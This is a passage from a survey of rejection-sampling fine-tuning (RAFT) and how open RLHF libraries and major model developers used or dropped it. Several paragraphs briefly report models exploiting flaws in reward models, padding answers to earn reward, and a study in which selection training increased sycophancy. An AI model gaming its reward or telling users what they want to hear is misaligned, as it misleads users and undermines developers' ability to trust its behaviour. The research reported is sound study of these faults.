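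A weighted sum suits qualities that people are willing to trade against each other. It is riskier for safety, because a high helpfulness score can outweigh a low safety score. With 90% of the weight on helpfulness and 10% on safety, the crude insults in Meta's example would score 0.59 and the refusal 0.46. Meta's threshold prevents this, at least for answers that the safety model correctly scores as unsafe.

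### From replacing PPO to preparing for other training

Directional Preference Alignment and the first four versions of Llama 2-Chat used fine-tuning on selected answers instead of PPO, as the only step that optimised the model against a reward. The fifth version of Llama 2-Chat used it before PPO, to give PPO a better starting point. The method has less to do in this second role because a later stage can make bad answers less likely, whereas selection only leaves them out of the data. The second role is more common among the well-documented models released since.

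*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained its next generation of models. The developers typically sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt, kept the one that the reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned the pretrained model on these answers together with other data. Then they applied DPO to recent human comparisons. They ran this cycle six times. They also tried PPO, but DPO needed less compute and did better, especially at following precise instructions. The selected answers were now one part of the fine-tuning data, and the developers called the whole fine-tuning stage SFT.

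Several problems from the RAFT experiments recurred at this larger scale. The early data had too many emoji and exclamation marks, so the team removed or modified those examples. It also limited the share of answers with phrases such as "I'm sorry". When the team kept only the coding answers that an earlier Llama model gave full marks, performance fell, mainly because the filter removed many of the hardest prompts. The team fixed this by revising the answers to some of those prompts until the answers passed.

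*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models improved at code when they trained on a larger model's output. The 405-billion-parameter model did not benefit from training on its own output and sometimes got worse. In response, the developers ran the generated programs and kept only dialogues in which the code passed all the checks. This suggests that a model gains little from its own answers unless something else, such as a test or a good reward model, helps identify the right ones. The paper gives no controlled comparison of the data with and without those checks, so the evidence is only suggestive.

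The Chinese company DeepSeek put filtered fine-tuning between two stages of reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its developers first trained a reasoning model with GRPO, then sampled several solutions to each problem and kept the correct and readable ones, which gave about 600,000 examples. They added about 200,000 on other subjects, such as writing and translation, partly reused from an earlier model's SFT data. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that they then trained the base model on this collection, rather than continuing from the model that had written the solutions. A second stage of GRPO followed.

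| Test | After first GRPO stage | After filtered fine-tuning | After second GRPO stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (chat) | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |

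With fine-tuning alone, the base model scored slightly higher in mathematics than the GRPO-trained model whose solutions it copied. On the two chat tests, however, at least 80% of the improvement shown in the table came from the second GRPO stage. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of selection either, because the middle stage changed both the starting point and the mix of data. DeepSeek also trained its helpfulness reward model on judgements made with ArenaHard's prompt format, so the final stage may have fitted that chat test in particular.

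DeepSeek, like Meta, trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers, with preferred and rejected answers of similar length overall so that the model would not favour long ones. It trained the safety model on answers to 106,000 prompts, each answer labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek assigned every general prompt to either the helpfulness or the safety set and used the matching model for its reward, as Meta did but without the threshold. It used these two models for reinforcement learning, and chose solutions for the filtered fine-tuning by correctness. It used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead the model to exploit their flaws.

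Lambert notes that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed the same recipe. It was still in use in July 2026, when *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) described a model for robots and other physical tasks. Its developers sampled four solutions per question from a model trained by reinforcement learning, filtered them, retrained from the pretrained checkpoint, and then began a second reinforcement learning stage. They did this because they considered reinforcement learning good at sharpening reasoning but resource-intensive to extend to a wide range of questions.

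*WHALE* (2026) trains a model together with the software around it. It updates the model's weights only by fine-tuning on accepted attempts, so this fine-tuning replaces reinforcement learning. A verifier decides which attempts to accept, and the system is not a general chat model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for chat training, instead applies reinforcement learning directly to prompts from HH-RLHF. An open reward model with 8 billion parameters scores the answers, and a length penalty discourages the model from writing longer answers to earn more reward.

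Selection with one general reward model can also change behaviour the developer did not mean to change. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested this on models with known faults. Each model wrote several answers, an open reward model picked among them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the winners. This reduced a model's tendency to exploit flaws in its reward in 13 of 20 runs, but it consistently increased sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. A safety model like Meta's would catch only the faults its annotators had labelled, so even developers who use selection only to prepare a model for later training have reason to test for such changes.

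## What open training libraries offered, and what users took up

Dong and colleagues had smaller teams in mind when they claimed that anyone who can run SFT on a model can run RAFT on it. Meta and DeepSeek have large engineering teams, so their use of filtered fine-tuning is weak evidence of whether smaller teams found RAFT easy to run. The code and documentation of open training libraries show what a smaller team had to do to run it, and which methods the libraries' developers thought worth maintaining.

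### The example in LMFlow

RAFT first reached the public through LMFlow. Diao, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *LMFlow*, present it as the toolkit's method for the last stage of RLHF, next to tools for continued pretraining, instruction tuning and inference. Elecfans' *RLHF实践中的框架使用与一些坑 (TRL, LMFlow)* (2023) is an electronics site's repost of a tutorial in which LMFlow's developers ran both RAFT and PPO on the HH-RLHF data. For RAFT, the user had four things to do:

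1. Fine-tune LLaMA-7B for one pass on the answers that people preferred.
2. Fine-tune a smaller model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, in the same way, then train it on the comparisons with low-rank adapters to make a reward model.
3. Merge the adapters into the reward model's weights with a script from the toolkit.
4. Run the RAFT script, which repeats the sampling, scoring and fine-tuning.

LMFlow supplies a script for each step, and the user edits a few settings such as the learning rate and the paths to the models. The developers also published a finished reward model, so a user could skip the second and third steps. In their example, the RAFT script ran for 20 rounds and took about three hours on eight A100 GPUs. In each round it generated 8,192 answers and kept 1,024.

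In the first attempt, the share of the model's answers containing a stray # eventually rose from about 3% to half. The starting model probably produced these signs because its training data marked each speaker's turn with "###". The average reward rose from about 2.7 to 3.4, as it would in a successful run, while a measure of variety dropped from 0.39 to 0.22.

PPO took more debugging than RAFT, which mostly required the developers to understand their data. For PPO, they also had to understand TRL's internals. They had to edit the library to print the KL estimates because they could not find a workable penalty by trying values. TRL also stopped with an error when an answer was too short, so they either removed the check or threw those answers away. Long prompts made PPO run out of memory during the second pass through the data.

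LMFlow's *Examples* lists reward modelling and RAFT as the two parts of alignment, and in December 2025 LMFlow's documentation still covered the class that runs RAFT. The documented default answer length is 16 to 48 tokens, which suits the film reviews of April 2023 but would cut off most chat answers.

The instructions are also out of date. The text and code of LMFlow's *Reward Modeling* label the two answers in each comparison "positive" and "negative", but the sample data on the same page labels them "chosen" and "rejected". Running the printed code on that sample would produce an error.

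The LMFlow toolkit as a whole was still maintained more than two and a half years after RAFT appeared. Good First Issue's *OptimalScale/LMFlow* listed a code change on 10 December 2025, 8,490 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks) and 84 open issues. That change may not have affected the RAFT code.

#### The Robin models

LMFlow's developers also released chat models called Robin, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. These did well on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged four tests of knowledge and reasoning. Robin-13B scored 59.1, compared with 51.8 for LLaMA-13B, the model it started from.

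Diao and colleagues made the Robin models by instruction tuning on a mixture of existing English and Chinese datasets, so Robin's scores are not evidence for RAFT. The same group had built RAFT into the same toolkit, but they report it in a separate table, with the HH-RLHF results already known from the December 2023 paper.

### A later recipe built from existing tools

In 2024, Dong and colleagues published a new official implementation of RAFT under RLHFlow, a collection of code for the stages of RLHF. The user has to run the four steps of the training loop separately, in order, and each step saves its result to disk for the next.

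| Step | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sample four answers to each prompt at temperature 1.0 | vLLM, with one process per GPU | a file of prompts and answers |
| Score every answer | a reward model | the same file with scores |
| Keep the best answer to each prompt | a short script | a training dataset |
| Fine-tune on the dataset | Axolotl, an open fine-tuning tool | new model weights |

This pipeline uses no reinforcement learning code. vLLM and Axolotl are general tools that many teams already use for other work, and the only step specific to RAFT is choosing the highest-scoring response for each prompt. The steps share only files, so their software doesn't need to be compatible. Dong and colleagues recommend separate environments for sampling and training, each with its own fixed package versions.

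The recipe is easy to follow but not quite ready to run. One of its two sampling scripts names its output gen_data.json, while the scoring command reads gen_data.jsonl. The sampling example uses an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3, but the training example uses a configuration file named for Gemma, a much smaller model from Google. The commands as printed would apparently train Gemma to imitate the larger model's answers, which may be useful, rather than to learn from its own best attempts.

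The instructions also cover only one round. To do another, the user points the sampler at the new weights, picks a fresh set of prompts and runs the steps again. Dong and colleagues provide several prompt sets, including a series with 20,000 prompts in each set. Stopping after one round would lose much of the method's benefit, as it did poorly as a single round in *AlpacaFarm*.

### What the user still has to decide

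The reward model matters more than anything else in the RAFT script, and its quality depends on fine-tuning the base model first, a stage that is easy to skip. LLaMA-7B predicted 79.5% of human choices with this fine-tuning and 71.6% without it, according to LMFlow. For LLaMA-13B, a second pass of fine-tuning raised accuracy from 81.8% to 84.6%. Larger adapters made no significant difference.

Lambert lists other sampling choices that a user has to make, including the temperature, the maximum length and the number of answers per prompt, and notes that many of the design choices have to be settled by experiment. In Lambert's version, the user fine-tunes the starting model on the selected answers, whereas RAFT continues from the latest model. Because the recipe has separate steps, a user can switch between the two by changing one path in the training configuration, and could do so by accident.

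Some errors would produce no error message. If the fine-tuning tool marks the turns of a conversation differently from the sampler, the model learns the wrong format. If the sampler lets the model continue past its answer and write the user's next question, the reward model scores an invented conversation. The LMFlow developers had the second problem with both RAFT and PPO, and fixed it by cutting each answer off at the next speaker's label.

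A team that can run SFT can run RAFT without any new kind of software, but it needs a good reward model and someone to read the selected answers.

### OpenRLHF: from a named script to none

OpenRLHF used to offer the method by name. The abstract of Hu and colleagues' 2024 paper on the framework lists RLHF, DPO and rejection sampling. The project still had a launch script for rejection sampling in early 2025. A copy of its front page from then, kept by the software index Ecosyste.ms, lists the script alongside PPO, DPO, iterative DPO, KTO (a method that learns from answers labelled good or bad) and knowledge distillation.

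By May 2026, Hu and colleagues had cut OpenRLHF's table of supervised and preference methods to SFT, DPO and reward model training. The table was the same in version 0.11.2, the release available in autumn 2026. An old copy of the rejection-sampling script would not help much, because the developers have renamed the framework's options and, according to its *Common CLI Options*, every launch script must now use the new names.

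The project also removed iterative DPO and KTO from the table, so this was more a general clear-out than a judgement on RAFT. It now prioritises reinforcement learning for agents, which are models that act over several steps and receive feedback from their surroundings. Its algorithms include PPO, GRPO, RLOO and, since September 2026, FlashREINFORCE, which uses a single answer per prompt and no critic. The abstract that Hu and colleagues published in November 2025 shows the same shift, covering RLHF and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards but not rejection sampling.

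OpenRLHF's reinforcement learning code keeps part of the idea, with an option to sample several answers to each prompt and filter them by score before the update. Users can also still assemble plain RAFT, because the SFT script accepts any file of questions and responses, including one that a reward model has filtered.

### TRL, verl and smaller tools

TRL, the library that Dong and colleagues used for their PPO baseline, reached version 1.0 on 31 March 2026. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) divides its methods into a stable group, whose interface users can rely on, and an experimental group. The stable group consists of SFT, DPO, reward modelling, RLOO, GRPO and close variants. Neither RAFT nor PPO is in the stable group, although TRL still offers PPO.

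The stable list is a better sign of demand than most, because Hugging Face decides whether to promote a method by weighing how much people use it against the work of maintaining it. Hugging Face's *Releases* show that the developers have also demoted methods, moving the trainers for online DPO and ORPO, another preference method, to the experimental group.

The announcement of version 1.0 compares TRL with eight other libraries. These are the five with the most conventional range of methods, with figures from March 2026:

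| Library | Preference methods | Reinforcement learning | Downloads a month | GitHub stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | DPO, KTO, ORPO and others | PPO, GRPO, RLOO and others | 3.0 million | 17,800 |
| verl | none | PPO, GRPO, RLOO and others | 101,600 | 20,200 |
| OpenRLHF | DPO | PPO, GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ | 3,600 | 9,200 |
| LLaMA-Factory | DPO, KTO, ORPO | PPO | 25,600 | 69,000 |
| torchtune | DPO | PPO | 370,900 | 5,700 |

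All five also offer SFT, so any of them can perform RAFT's training step. Hugging Face's comparison has no row for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, possibly because the training library only runs the SFT step, and the sampling and selection happen elsewhere.

verl is an exception in an interesting way. ByteDance Seed's *verl 0.8.0* (2026) describes it as a reinforcement learning library, and the 2025 code for RAFT++ runs on it. SourcePulse's *Minimal-RL by RLHFlow* lists that code as a comparison of RAFT++ with REINFORCE and GRPO. RAFT++ has to measure how far each token's probability has moved since sampling, which PPO-style software does anyway, so a reinforcement learning library is a convenient place for it. But the original attraction of RAFT was that it did not need such a library. Hugging Face rates the infrastructure that verl requires as a "very high" burden, and a team that has already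 set it up saves little effort by choosing RAFT++ over GRPO.

A few small tools still use the name RAFT. halo-forge's *RAFT Training* documents a command for training models that write code. In each of the example configuration's five rounds, the model writes eight programs per prompt, a compiler checks them, and the tool fine-tunes the model on those that pass. The option to run the compiled programs is off in this configuration, so a program that compiles but gives the wrong answer can enter the training data.

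AlignTune, another toolkit, offers "raft" as a named algorithm and runs it through TRL. In August 2026, ram-lexsi (2026) published *aligntune-testrun-RAFT*, a half-billion-parameter model trained this way. As its title suggests, this was a test of the software, so it is evidence that the option exists but not that it is widely used.

### What the counts can measure

In November 2024, RLHFlow's RAFT repository had 14 stars on GitHub, while the group's recipe for online RLHF and iterative DPO had 407 and its code for training reward models had 781.

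By early 2026, the iterative DPO recipe had 536 stars, according to SourcePulse's *Online-RLHF by RLHFlow*. The reward model code had almost doubled to 1,527 stars, according to SourcePulse's *RLHF-Reward-Modeling by RLHFlow*. The newer repository with the RAFT++ code had 256 stars, so the method drew more interest as part of a comparison with GRPO than it had as a standalone recipe.

The count of 14 understates interest in RAFT, because the repository had only 12 commits and no releases, and people who wanted RAFT could already get it from LMFlow. LMFlow's 8,490 stars don't measure interest in RAFT alone, since the toolkit has many uses. Diao and colleagues present two models that LMFlow helped train, AstroLLaMA-Chat for astronomy and MarineGPT for marine science, as examples of adapting a model to a specialized field.

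Stars are also a weak measure of use in general. In the table above, LLaMA-Factory has 12 times as many stars as torchtune but a fourteenth of the downloads. Downloads are an imperfect measure too, because automated systems can install the same package many times a day, and users who install a library directly from its source code may not be counted. Torchtune had not had a release for 11 months when Hugging Face recorded its 370,900 monthly downloads.

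The larger problem with measuring RAFT's use is that a team can use the method without being counted. A developer who samples answers with vLLM, scores them and passes the best to TRL's SFT trainer is recorded only as a user of vLLM and SFT. Meta's Llama 3 developers did much the same on a far larger scale and called the stage SFT. PPO and GRPO are harder to write from scratch, so most people who use them need a library's trainer, which makes their use easier to see. The low counts for RAFT are good evidence that few people wanted it as a packaged product, but they can't be used to estimate how many people fine-tune on their model's best answers.

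### Why DPO and then GRPO became the simple choice

RAFT was simpler than PPO, but DPO, which appeared about a month later, was simpler still. With DPO, a team can train the chat model directly on a set of human comparisons, without building a reward model or sampling responses from the model. Hugging Face describes this as the point when parts of the training system that had seemed fundamental became optional.

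DPO's popularity probably owed more to convenience than to results, since RAFT did better in several of the later comparisons. The public datasets of preference pairs that were ready to use probably helped too.

DPO's main weakness is that it usually learns from a fixed set of answers, often written by other models. *unraveling rlhf and its variants engineering insights*, a post by OpenRLHF's developers, likens it to REINFORCE on old data, with a reward of +1 for each preferred answer and −1 for each rejected one. The post warns that training can lower the probability of both answers at once. Llama 3.1's developers countered this by adding a loss term that raises the likelihood of the preferred answer, the same loss RAFT uses.

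Another remedy is iterative DPO, which brings back the reward model and fresh samples. Its pipeline is nearly identical to RAFT's, except that the selection script saves a losing answer as well as the winner, and the trainer runs DPO instead of SFT. A team that already samples and scores answers can use the losing ones with little extra work. This may be why RLHFlow's developers put more work into the iterative DPO recipe, which they were still updating in November 2024, six weeks after their last change to the RAFT repository.

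GRPO then became popular for mathematics, code and tool use, where a program can often check answers in place of a reward model. By 2026 the libraries handled the difficult parts of running it, such as moving new weights into the sampling engine. In OpenRLHF, a user switches from PPO to GRPO by changing one option and requesting several answers per prompt. TRL can run GRPO on a single GPU without a separate system for coordinating machines.

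RAFT users have to write the loop and join the files themselves, or rely on an older example whose instructions no longer quite match the code. In 2026, using GRPO from a maintained library may therefore take fewer steps than using RAFT, even though GRPO is a more complicated algorithm.
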